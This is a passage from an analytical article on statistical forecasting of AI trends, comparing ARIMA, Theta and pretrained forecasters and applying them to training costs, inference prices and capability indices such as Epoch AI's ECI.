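| Repeat the last value | 4.89 | 3.17 | 3.79 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 3.79 | 3.13 | 3.63 |
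| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.96 | 2.70 | 3.63 |
| MetaARIMA | 3.82 | 3.09 | 3.48 |
| Theta | 3.66 | 2.61 | 3.45 |

On M3, automatic ARIMA beat repeating the last value by about 1%, while Theta, a very simple method explained below, beat it by 18%. Repeating the last value for six years scored 3.17. It would score 3.5 on a perfectly straight line and about 1.8 on a random walk without drift, which suggests that many of these series had strong trends and that automatic ARIMA gained almost nothing from them on average.

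A few very bad forecasts could account for much of that result, because a mean is sensitive to extremes. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that one nearly constant series out of 47 in another benchmark raised two methods' mean scores by six orders of magnitude. It also cites an analysis of M3 by Koning and colleagues, which found that many gaps between competitors were too small to distinguish from chance. Theta has the lowest error in all three collections, so its lead is probably real, but its size on a typical series is uncertain.

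A better way of choosing p, d and q does not make ARIMA as accurate as Theta on yearly data. Cerqueira and colleagues trained MetaARIMA on M4, using its 23,000 yearly series to learn which ARIMA models tend to work on which kinds of data. MetaARIMA was still less accurate than Theta on all three yearly collections. It considered only d = 0 and d = 1, so the second differences that the ordinary search occasionally chooses can't be the main reason for ARIMA's weak results. Cerqueira and colleagues suspect that yearly series are too short to provide much information for choosing a model.

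Trying more models can even make forecasts worse. On the monthly and quarterly data, MetaARIMA improved as the number of candidates per series rose to about 30, then deteriorated. The MetaARIMA paper attributes this to overfitting, since a longer list gives more chances for one candidate to look good by accident. Getting d wrong reduces accuracy even more. A moving-average model with no differencing, whose forecasts return to the historical average after one step, scored 7.56 on M3's yearly series, more than twice the error of repeating the last value.

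### Why half a trend can beat a whole one

The Theta method won the original M3 competition. It fits a straight line to the data, doubles each point's distance from that line, smooths the resulting series to get a flat forecast, and averages that forecast with the extended line. This is equivalent to starting from a smoothed current level and adding half the line's slope at each step.

It may seem strange to estimate a trend and then throw half of it away. But the estimate is noisy, and a long forecast multiplies its error. Suppose the true drift is μ, the steps have standard deviation s, and there are n of them. Over h steps, using the estimated drift in full adds an error variance of h² × s²/n. Halving the drift cuts this to a quarter, but it also introduces a systematic error of hμ/2. Halving gives the lower expected squared error when

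μ²/4 + s²/(4n) < s²/n, or |μ| < 1.73 × s/√n.

So forecasting with half the estimated trend is better than using the full trend when the true drift is less than about 1.7 standard errors from zero. That is plausible for a noisy economic series with 20 observations, but much less plausible for the ECI, whose estimated half-yearly drift of 6.05 points is about 3.5 standard errors above zero.

The three test forecasts from the previous section are consistent with this calculation. Starting from the latest value and adding half the fitted slope would have missed by 10.6 points on average, compared with 6.5 for the random walk with its full drift. Three forecasts are weak evidence, but Theta can be expected to lag behind a series that rises this steadily because it adds only half the slope, so its record on business and economic data is a poor reason to use it for AI.

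Averaging forecasts from different methods has a similar rationale, and combinations took most of the top places in M4. If two forecasts have equal error variances and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times the variance of either one. The typical error therefore falls by 13% at ρ = 0.5 but by only 2.5% at ρ = 0.9. Equal weights are a sensible default for short series because estimating the weights from so little data would add the kind of error that averaging is meant to reduce.

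On the ECI, the random walk with drift and the trend line would both have been too low in all three tests. Because every error has the same sign, the average forecast's error is exactly halfway between the two methods' errors, at 7.2 points. Averaging protects an analyst who doesn't know which method is worse, but it can't correct a mistake all the methods share.

### Pretrained forecasters

A newer alternative is a neural network trained on a very large collection of series. It forecasts an unfamiliar series without being fitted to it. Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM are examples.

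Pretrained forecasting models are hard to test fairly because their training data may include the standard benchmarks. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi avoided this by forecasting from 1 January 2026, after the release of every model in their comparison. They scored thirteen methods on about 2,250 series covering Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates. The pretrained models won clearly on five of the seven groups of series. Theta ranked first on electricity, and no method clearly beat any other on exchange rates.

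Automatic ARIMA did slightly worse than Theta overall, with an average rank of 7.5 out of 13 across the seven groups, against 7.2 for Theta. Theta ranked better on Wikipedia, electricity and exchange rates, and ARIMA ranked better on weather and air quality. The ARIMA search took a median of 3.8 seconds per series, about 90 times as long as Theta, which matters to a retailer with a million products but not to someone forecasting three AI series.

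The forecast intervals are more relevant here. The pretrained models' nominal 80% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the actual values, and Salesforce's Moirai 2 covered only 71% on average. Automatic ARIMA covered about 85% on average, though coverage ranged from 72% on weather to 96% on daily page views. An analyst who cares about the risk of a surprisingly large training run might reasonably prefer ARIMA's wider intervals, even if its forecasts are somewhat less accurate on average.

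None of these series is as short as the AI ones. The study used hourly, daily, weekly and monthly data but no yearly data, and its hourly series had up to 2,016 observations. Cerqueira and colleagues also tested pretrained models, but only on monthly collections. On M3's monthly series, which average 117 observations, Chronos-2's error was 6% lower than automatic ARIMA's. These results are very little evidence of how a pretrained model would perform with seven or fourteen points.

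The networks' largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, and page views make up most of TimesFM's training data. TimesFM models' advantage over Chronos models on the same series was also larger for Wikipedia than for other data. This modest difference suggests that pretraining helps most with data similar to the training data. Few training collections can contain many series that resemble data on a single decade of record-setting AI models.

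### The costs of 53 technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes the large test closest in subject to AI training costs. Farmer and Lafond collected historical data on 53 technologies, whose costs tended to fall exponentially but at very different rates. This pattern generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows exponentially.

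Their model is a random walk with drift for the logarithm of cost, with one addition:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + v_t + θ × v_(t−1)

Here y is log cost, μ is the average yearly change, v is a random shock and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that carries over into this year's change. This model is an ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant, and it becomes a random walk with drift when θ is zero.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, another name for rolling-origin evaluation. They especially wanted to know whether the model could predict the size of its own errors. A forecast that misses by 30% is not necessarily bad if the forecaster said in advance that misses of that size were likely.

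For the plain random walk, the theory gives a simple formula. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes, forecasts h steps ahead, and divides the error by the technology's own noise, also estimated from those m changes. The expected squared value of the result is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The second bracket is the same as in the half-yearly ECI forecast above. The factor in front accounts for uncertainty in the noise estimate. If the past few changes happened to vary unusually little, the estimated noise is too small and the scaled error becomes very large.

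*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up by Lafond and colleagues, applied this formula to forecasts with m = 5, an even shorter history than the half-yearly ECI. The factor in front is 2 for m = 5, compared with 1.07 for m = 30. With m = 5, two-thirds of the variance in the second bracket at ten steps ahead comes from not knowing the drift. With three or fewer changes (m ≤ 3), the expected squared error is infinite, so a forecaster can't give a meaningful average size for the errors on this scale.

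The θ term makes errors accumulate faster when it is positive. Under the model, the forecast error has a variance of

σ² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ]

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. The follow-up's related model, which forecasts cost from cumulative production, uses a value of 0.19 for this parameter. With m = 5, that value hardly affects the variance one step ahead, but it makes the interval about 13% wider at ten steps, for the same amount of year-to-year variation.

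According to the abstract, the approximation "works well". After scaling, errors from different technologies and horizons fell onto roughly the same distribution. This is useful because both volatile and steady technologies can then be used to test the same formula. The formula estimates how large the forecast errors are likely to be, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

More recently, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) wrote in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that actual renewable costs have typically stayed inside the method's 95% intervals. Farmer helped develop the method, so he isn't an independent judge, and very wide intervals would also pass this check. The historical sample may also favour the method, because technologies that never got cheaper are less likely to have decades of cost data.

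### Borrowing from other series

Farmer and Lafond's approach pools data from many technologies to estimate parameters that a single short series cannot estimate precisely, such as the carry-over parameter θ. With six changes, the standard error of an estimated correlation between neighbouring steps is roughly 1/√6, or 0.41, which is too large to detect a true value of 0.19. With a thousand independent changes, the standard error would be about 0.03. An analyst can then use the pooled estimate of θ for a new technology with only a few observations.

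Pooling also makes it possible to check prediction intervals. A 95% interval should miss the actual value once in 20 forecasts. A series long enough for only three forecasts will usually show no misses, even if the interval is much too narrow, but hundreds of forecasts across dozens of technologies can show whether the intervals miss too often.

Whether to borrow the slope itself is a harder question. Baumgärtner and Farmer tested this on the installation and other non-panel costs of solar power in 42 countries. They compared a model that gave each country its own slope, or rate of cost decline, with models that used a shared slope. They fitted each model to five-year windows and forecast the years that followed. The model with separate slopes was clearly the least accurate, and the models with shared slopes were about equally accurate.

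The difference was significant at the 99% level in three statistical tests, but none of them allowed for costs being correlated across countries. The authors estimate that the 42 national series contain only about five independent ones. They also expect the disadvantage of separate slopes to shrink, or even reverse, with longer training windows.

The trade-off between the two approaches is easy to calculate. A country's own slope, estimated from m changes, has an error variance of about σ²/m. The shared slope has no such noise, but it differs from the country's true slope by however much countries really vary. Separate slopes are worth estimating when

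m > (variance of the yearly noise) / (variance of the true slopes).

In the solar data, the standard deviation is 0.42 for the noise and about 0.11 for the slopes, which puts the threshold at 15 observations. The 0.11 figure excludes three unusually steep slopes, and including them would lower the threshold. But above the threshold, the choice between the shared slope and a country's own slope made little practical difference. In every country with at least 15 observations, the shared slope was inside the 90% confidence interval for the country's own slope.

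Research on technology forecasting contains few other tests like these. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) found 25 relevant studies of trend extrapolation among 5,498 search results. They concluded that more evidence was needed to show whether newer hybrid methods beat traditional ones.

*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) directly compares methods for forecasting monthly uploads to an online archive of scientific papers, in 148 subject areas, three years ahead. Some series were too short for the fitting routine to handle other ARIMA models, so the study used ARIMA(1,0,1) for all of them. This avoided unstable model selection, but it also left the data undifferenced (d = 0) even though many series were growing. The paper reports that ARIMA sometimes extended accelerating growth, which is odd, because forecasts from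 a stationary ARIMA(1,0,1) should level off at the series average.

Even so, ARIMA was a safer choice than an S-curve, which assumes slow growth, then rapid growth, then saturation. Their median errors were similar, 38% for ARIMA and 36% for the S-curve, but their mean errors were 50% and 985%. When a subject had not yet grown much, the fitted S-curve sometimes predicted a large growth spurt just after the end of the data. An S-curve forecast depends on when growth will speed up or stop, and a good fit to early data gives almost no information about that.

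Glavackij and colleagues also trained a neural network on many subjects at once. Its advantage over ARIMA was largest early in a subject's history. Its median error was 32%, against 52% for ARIMA, with the first third of each series available, and 25% against 27% with the first two-thirds. This is consistent with pooling mattering most when a series is short.

However, the network had access to information that real forecasters don't have. Glavackij and colleagues separated training and test data by subject rather than by date, so when the network forecast one subject from an early date, it could draw on patterns from other subjects in later years. It may have learned from them that uploads to the archive would keep growing. The comparison therefore probably overstates the benefit of pooling. It also covered only a small test group of subjects.

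*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts from experts and statistical models against the actual costs of energy technologies in 2019. The models did better, but both groups of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology, so averaging the two would again have helped little.

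### From falling prices to rising budgets

The error formula for the 53 technologies may not apply to AI training cost, because those technologies mostly became cheaper per unit, while the cost of training a frontier model is a total bill. Ignoring overheads, that bill equals the price of one computation multiplied by the number of computations. Engineering progress lowers the price, but companies decide how many computations to buy.

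The price of computation and the cost of training can move in opposite directions. Training costs have grown about 2.4-fold a year. If the price of computation had fallen by 30% a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), companies would have needed to buy 3.4 times as much computation each year for costs to grow that fast. Farmer and Lafond's results are relevant to forecasting the price, but they are not direct evidence about how much a company will decide to spend.

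Training costs also have a different kind of noise from solar panel prices. Panel prices reflect thousands of production and purchasing decisions, whose effects partly cancel out. One company set the last record in Epoch AI's cost table by training Grok 4, which cost ten times the previous record. A forecast interval that worked for panel prices could easily be too narrow for a series that depends on so few decisions.

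Rising budgets also face a limit that falling prices don't, because a price can keep halving without reaching zero. If the cost of a single training run started at $500 million in 2025 and grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach about $3.2 trillion in 2035. Growth has to slow before then, but a random walk with constant drift provides no information about when.

Baumgärtner and Farmer run into the same problem with the amount of renewable power rather than its price. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so installation has to slow before then. A slowdown would make it easier to distinguish Moore's law, which predicts cost from the date, from Wright's law, which predicts it from cumulative production. The two have been hard to tell apart because both predict an exponential fall in cost when production grows exponentially. The follow-up to Farmer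 and Lafond found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

The two rules could give very different forecasts for solar power if installation growth slowed. If panel costs fall by 12% a year while cumulative installation grows by 30% a year, Wright's law implies that slowing this growth to 10% would reduce the yearly fall in cost to about 4.5%. Moore's law would still predict 12%. Similarly, as long as computing budgets grow exponentially, forecasts of AI capability based on the calendar and on training compute may look equally good. Past accuracy would then be little help in choosing between them once spending growth slowed.

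Splitting a total cost into its parts can reveal a coming slowdown that is not visible in the total. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper per year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have stayed roughly flat, so the total must fall more slowly as turbines become a smaller share of it. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a single exponential trend would not predict. For AI, this is a reason to forecast the price and quantity of computation separately, if there are enough data for each. However, every added component needs its own parameters, and Baumgärtner and Farmer could not show statistically that their detailed model beat a simpler one for solar and wind.

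The AI series cannot do much to make up for one another's shortness, either. Baumgärtner and Farmer measure how many independent series a group contains with

N* = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

where the λ values are the eigenvalues of the series' covariance matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. Three unrelated series of equal variance give 3. If training cost, the ECI and the time horizon had pairwise correlations of 0.8 in their changes, they would count as only 1.3 series. The true correlations are unknown, but all three measures depend on many of the same companies, and often on the same models.

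## Fits to the cost of training AI models

No published study appears to fit an ARIMA model to the cost of AI training or the amount of computation it uses. The growth rate most people quote, 2.4x a year, comes from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost for 45 models released since 2016. The paper projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

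### Where 2.4x a year comes from

The sample includes only models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. The exact cut-off matters little, since the full paper reports similar growth for the top three, five and twenty. But a model could make the top ten and still be very cheap to train. Epoch AI's cost table lists the translation system GNMT at $200,000 in September 2016 and the vision model PolyNet at $600 less than two months later.

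Cottier and colleagues estimated costs in three ways. In their main method, the developer owns the chips, and the training run pays for the value they lose while it lasts:

hardware cost = value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip loses roughly 32% of its value in a year (8,760 hours). That value includes the chip's share of the servers and the network. If it is $15,000 (a figure picked for illustration), ten million chip-hours cost $5.5 million, plus electricity.

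The second method multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud rental price. This roughly doubles the estimated costs but barely changes their growth rate, which is 2.6x a year. The third method adds the cost of staff and experiments, and Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Staff pay made up 29 to 49% of the total for these models, so the 2.4x series leaves out a large part of the cost of developing a model.

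The individual estimates are rough. For a model trained on GPUs, the full paper gives a 90% range from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. The range is wider for Google's own chips, which have no sale price. Meta's OPT-175B is one of the few models with an independent figure. The cost calculated from its training log is $1.98 million, while the main method gives $700,000. If every model's cost were off by the same factor, the estimated growth rate would not change, but the error would matter a great deal for predicting when costs will pass a particular dollar amount.

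The June 2024 announcement gives a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x for the growth rate, and the current version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Both imply a standard error of about 0.11 in the logarithm of the growth rate, so the revision changed the confidence level but not the estimated uncertainty.

That uncertainty compounds quickly. Over three years, costs grow 8-fold at 2.0x a year, 14-fold at 2.4x and 30-fold at 3.1x. An ordinary regression on the 59 rounded costs in Epoch AI's current table gives growth of 2.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 3.3x, so the 2.4x that Epoch AI states beside the table is plausible but a little low. The cost of a single model is more uncertain than the trend, because models scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of a factor of six in either direction.

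Extrapolating this line to mid-2027 gives $230 million, with a 90% forecast interval of $9 million to $5.8 billion for a single model. The billion-dollar projection is higher because it is for the most expensive model, while the line describes a typical model in the sample. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million in March 2023. If the cost of the largest run grows from there at 2.4x a year, it passes $1 billion in late 2026. At 3.1x a year it does so in January 2026, and at 2.0x in November 2027.

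### Why earlier estimates ran from 1.6x to 11.5x

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is growth of 11.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated that cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1x. That estimate combines two methods of calculating cost. The table below uses only the method with more data, which gives slightly faster growth.

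| Published | Quantity | Models | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Compute | Largest runs | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5x |
| 2023 | Cost | 124 notable systems | 2009 to 2022 | 3.2x |
| 2023 | Cost | 101 notable systems | Sept. 2015 to 2022 | 2.8x |
| 2023 | Cost | 25 large-scale systems | Oct. 2015 to June 2022 | 1.6x |
| 2024 | Cost, owned chips | 45 models in the top ten | 2016 to 2024 | 2.4x |
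| 2024 | Cost, rented chips | The same models | 2016 to 2024 | 2.6x |

The choice of period accounts for about half of the gap between 3.2x and 2.4x, because starting in 2015 instead of 2009 lowers the older estimate to 2.8x. The rest comes from using different models and two more years of data. The definition of cost affects the growth rate less. In the 2023 report, using the price of the actual chips in each system instead of the average chip price roughly doubled the cost estimates but left the growth rate for the same systems almost unchanged.

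The choice of models has the largest effect on the fitted growth rate. Over nearly the same years, cost grew 2.8x a year for all notable systems but only 1.6x for large-scale systems, those that used far more compute than was normal for their date. DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo systems were so far above everything else at the start of the period that later growth looks slow. Epoch AI pointed out that the gap in growth rates could not last long, because ordinary systems would overtake the large ones.

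The two rates lead to very different forecasts of when a single training run would cost 1% of American GDP, or $233 billion. If costs grow from that of the most expensive system of 2022, the report's forecast is 2032 at the rate for all systems and 2047 at the large-scale rate.

OpenAI's 11.5x measures growth in compute, and chips keep getting cheaper, so the figure has to be converted to dollars before it can be compared with the others. The compute a dollar buys had been growing about 1.3x a year, so 11.5x in compute means about 8.8x in dollars. At that rate, the $600,000 that Epoch AI's table gives for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 would have become $31 billion five years later. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast.

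Training costs did not keep growing so fast, but the original estimate also depended heavily on one model, AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI calculated that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's current table gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet and 6.5 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Zero, a 1,400-fold increase, or 4.2x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 11.5x and 2.4x a year, and the conversion from compute to dollars accounts for a little under a fifth.

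The estimate for AlphaGo Zero also affects how much growth appears to have slowed afterward. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, compute in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend predicted about ten doublings. If OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero is right, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute, and growth almost stopped. With the lower estimate, the record rose from 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP in May 2018 to 3.1 × 10^23 in May 2020, which is five doublings in two years, slower than OpenAI's trend but far from a halt.

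Epoch AI ran into this problem in its analysis of frontier compute up to May 2024, which used the older, higher estimates for the AlphaGo systems. Compute grew 3.3x a year after 2018 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master in the data, and 4.2x a year without them. Epoch AI preferred to leave them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. This is sensible, but it makes the recent growth rate depend on a judgement about two programs from 2017.

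### ARIMA on ten yearly costs

Since nobody has published an ARIMA fit, here is a simple one. The data are the costliest model of each year in Epoch AI's table:

| Year | Costliest model | Estimated cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | GNMT | $200,000 | |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | $600,000 | × 3 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | $100,000 | ÷ 6 |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | $4 million | × 40 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | $2 million | ÷ 2 |
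| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | $4 million | × 2 |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $5 million | × 1.25 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 million | × 8 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | $50 million | × 1.25 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | $500 million | × 10 |

The KPSS test indicates that the logarithms of these costs should be differenced once. The test statistic is 0.87 for the ten log costs, well above the critical value of 0.463, and 0.08 for the nine differences between consecutive values. A random walk with drift is therefore the natural starting point.

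The average step is a factor of 2.4, the same growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found. The match is not very informative, because costs rose 2,500-fold in nine years and any path between those endpoints would have given the same average. The standard deviation of the steps is a factor of 5.2, so a typical year's deviation from the average is about twice as large as a typical year's growth.

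The next table compares the random walk with a regression line through the same ten values and with a random walk fitted to the highest cost to date. In years that set no new record, such as 2018, this last series repeats the previous record. The intervals include uncertainty about the drift or slope, as in the worked ECI forecast above.

| Method | Growth a year | Forecast for 2027 | 90% forecast interval | Chance of exceeding $1 billion |
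|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, costliest of each year | 2.4x | $2.8 billion | $23 million to $350 billion | 65% |
| Random walk, record so far | 2.4x | $2.8 billion | $160 million to $50 billion | 74% |
| Regression line, costliest of each year | 2.2x | $790 million | $71 million to $8.8 billion | 43% |

All three methods are compatible with the billion-dollar projection, but they would be compatible with almost any plausible result. The first interval runs from less than the cost of GPT-4 to several hundred times the cost of Grok 4, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

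The central forecasts differ because of Grok 4, which cost 3.2 times the regression line's value for 2025. The regression treats most of that excess as temporary, so it predicts that the most expensive model of 2026 will cost about $350 million, less than Grok 4. The random walk treats the whole jump as permanent and adds two more years of growth to it.

Dropping the Grok 4 row lowers the random walk's forecast for 2027 from $2.8 billion to $400 million, and the line's from $790 million to $360 million. Most of the disagreement between the methods therefore comes from that one data point. The random walk is much less stable on training costs than it was on the capability index, where dropping the latest model moved its forecast by one point.

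The steps have a correlation of −0.67 from one year to the next, meaning that big rises tend to follow falls and vice versa. This pattern is expected from a line with independent noise but not from a true random walk. If the random walk is given a term for the previous error with a weight θ of −1, each forecast cancels the whole of that error, and the model becomes equivalent to the regression line. Adding the term improves AICc by 1.6 points, even after the heavy penalty for an extra parameter with only nine steps.

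The data favour the line, but not conclusively. Part of the reversal probably does not reflect what companies spent. Independent estimation errors would account for nearly half of the variance of the steps, and they create false reversals here as they do on the capability index. Much of the rest comes from 2018, when Epoch AI's table has only two models, both cheap. The record series leaves out that dip, so its interval is much narrower, but the lower end is still well below the $500 million that Grok 4 had already cost.

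Based on these ten numbers, it seems somewhat more likely than not that a training run will pass $1 billion by the end of 2027. The three probabilities range from 43% to 74%, and the choice between them depends mainly on how much weight to give Grok 4.

### Costs that the series leaves out

Epoch AI's cost table still ends with Grok 4. No comparable public estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so a billion-dollar training run may already have happened without appearing in the data.

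The table also omits GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. If so, the more capable model had the smaller training run. Neither the record cost to date nor the cost of each year's most expensive model can show a drop like that. A forecast of the most expensive run could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to the cost of the most capable model.

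Developers have also moved spending towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and towards inference, which means running the finished model. A series of training costs excludes inference. It includes reinforcement learning, but that is difficult to account for. The older rows of Epoch AI's table, for example, imply that DeepMind got about a thousand times as much computation per dollar for AlphaStar, a video-game player from 2019, as for AlphaGo Zero two years before. Chips improved far less than that, so the cost and compute estimates for at least one of these systems probably cover different work. AlphaGo Zero's cost estimate may include the simulated games while its compute estimate leaves them out. Such errors mattered little while most frontier models learned by predicting text, but they could matter a lot if a large share of a training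 budget goes into generating attempts.

Splitting compute growth into parts gives some idea of where cost growth comes from and when it might slow. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in a training run has grown 1.7x a year, the length of the run 1.5x, and the speed of each chip 1.4x. Faster chips add computation without necessarily adding cost. The other two factors together have increased chip-hours 2.6x a year, the same rate Cottier and colleagues found for cloud costs. This suggests that the price of an hour on a frontier chip has stayed about the same, although the two estimates come from different samples.

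The length of a training run cannot keep growing at that pace. Epoch AI separately estimates that run length has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, frontier models would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and other trends continued, chip-hours would rise about 5-fold over the next three years instead of 17-fold. Developers could compensate by buying more chips, so cost growth might not slow.

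### The price of using a model

As more money goes into inference, the price of using a model is also worth forecasting, but the public record of prices is even shorter than the record of training costs. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices for text and code models. Zhu estimated that, for a fixed level of capability, the price of a token (a word or part of a word) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

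That rate is based on thousands of prices but only 18 monthly changes, and two of those changes, in February and September 2025, account for half of the total fall. Cheap and capable new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data in those months. If the series starts one month later, the rate drops to 35% a year. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

A change of source at the end of the series caused a worse problem. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, included prices for that month and reported that prices fell 52% a year. Zhu had taken the August prices from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived pages. The median change was zero for models with a price in both July and August, so the apparent fall came from the change of source. The revised version uses prices only through July.

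What a user pays to complete a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses, which varies widely between models. The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The revision withdraws this result, and the new estimates show why, since even the direction of the price change depends on the length of the rolling window Zhu uses to estimate it. The price per task rises fast enough to more than double in a year with a 7-month window, but falls by 38% a year with a 13-month window.

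Neither window establishes a trend, so this is not evidence that a trend reversed. The 95% interval for the 7-month window runs from a 15% fall to a nearly sixfold rise, and for the 13-month window from a 77% fall to an 86% rise. The two also cover different periods, because a window produces its first change only once it is full. The shorter window yields ten monthly changes, starting in September 2025, and the longer one yields four, starting in March 2026. Converting four months to a yearly rate triples the change over those months, including the noise. Zhu also had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months.

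Zhu says the per-token rate describes the months in the data and "supports no forecast of later ones". That seems right, and it applies even more strongly to the per-task series.

The estimates also depend on how Zhu measures capability. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on a common scale, and six of them showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59% to 32% in the calculation that treats each capability score as exact. The removal changed the distances between models' scores, a problem that also affects growth rates on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

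## Fits to measures of AI capability

Most published estimates of growth in training cost fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and differ in which models they include, but researchers disagree about which curve to fit to capability. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted the results of models released later. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, but several kinds of accelerating curve fitted them about equally well.

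### Eight curves on four measures

The first two measures are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch added an older score for GPT-3.5 to the ECI, so the series starts in March 2022. The third measure combines several mathematics benchmarks. Epoch rescaled it linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the ECI. This changes the slope of a trend but not whether it curves, so it doesn't affect which shape fits best. The fourth measure comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow external tools.

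These are the eight curves, where y is the measure and t is the time in years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, then a new constant rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | The rate changes at most once |
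| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t_0)^p, with p above 1 | The rate rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate tends to rise by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t_0 − t) | Capability becomes infinite at time t_0 |

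Since the time horizon is already in logarithms, any of the accelerating curves means that the horizon itself grows faster than exponentially.

Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways. One uses only models that beat every earlier model, and another uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turn the records into daily series, either by repeating the best score until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. The choice changes how much weight each period gets. The 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus count as a single step in the list of records but as 352 observations in a daily series. Releases that come close together get more weight in the list.

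Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, a rolling-origin evaluation in which the training data grow by one observation at a time. The main score was the error on AI models released within six months after the training data ended. Epoch chose that horizon in advance, which kept it from picking the one that gave the neatest answer.

The first training window ended in June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between that date and April 2026 for the ECI, four for the time horizon, three for mathematics and two for WeirdML. The test produces more forecasts than this because its windows overlap, but forecasts from overlapping windows tend to be right or wrong together.

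Epoch then checked how easily the ranking changed by dropping each observation in turn (or, for daily series, each block of 10% of the days) and recording which curves could beat the winner. It counted a curve among the best performers if the curve won in at least 5% of these trials. For a series of up to 20 models, one trial is at least 5% of the total, so a curve qualifies if removing a single model would put it ahead.

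The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. A single line did best on WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML limits attempts and tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change in slope.

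The reasoning split has an advantage that no real forecaster had. Epoch's test hides later scores from each fit, but it doesn't hide the idea of separating reasoning models from the rest. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of them, in September 2024, three months after the first ECI window closed. The label is also imprecise, because companies began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning in the same few months. The test therefore supports a change in 2024 more strongly than it supports any one cause. (Tests that estimate the date of a break are a separate matter, covered in the next section.)

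### Why the choice of curve matters

The seven half-yearly ECI values used earlier are enough to show how far apart near-tied curves can be. Fitting five of the shapes by least squares gives:

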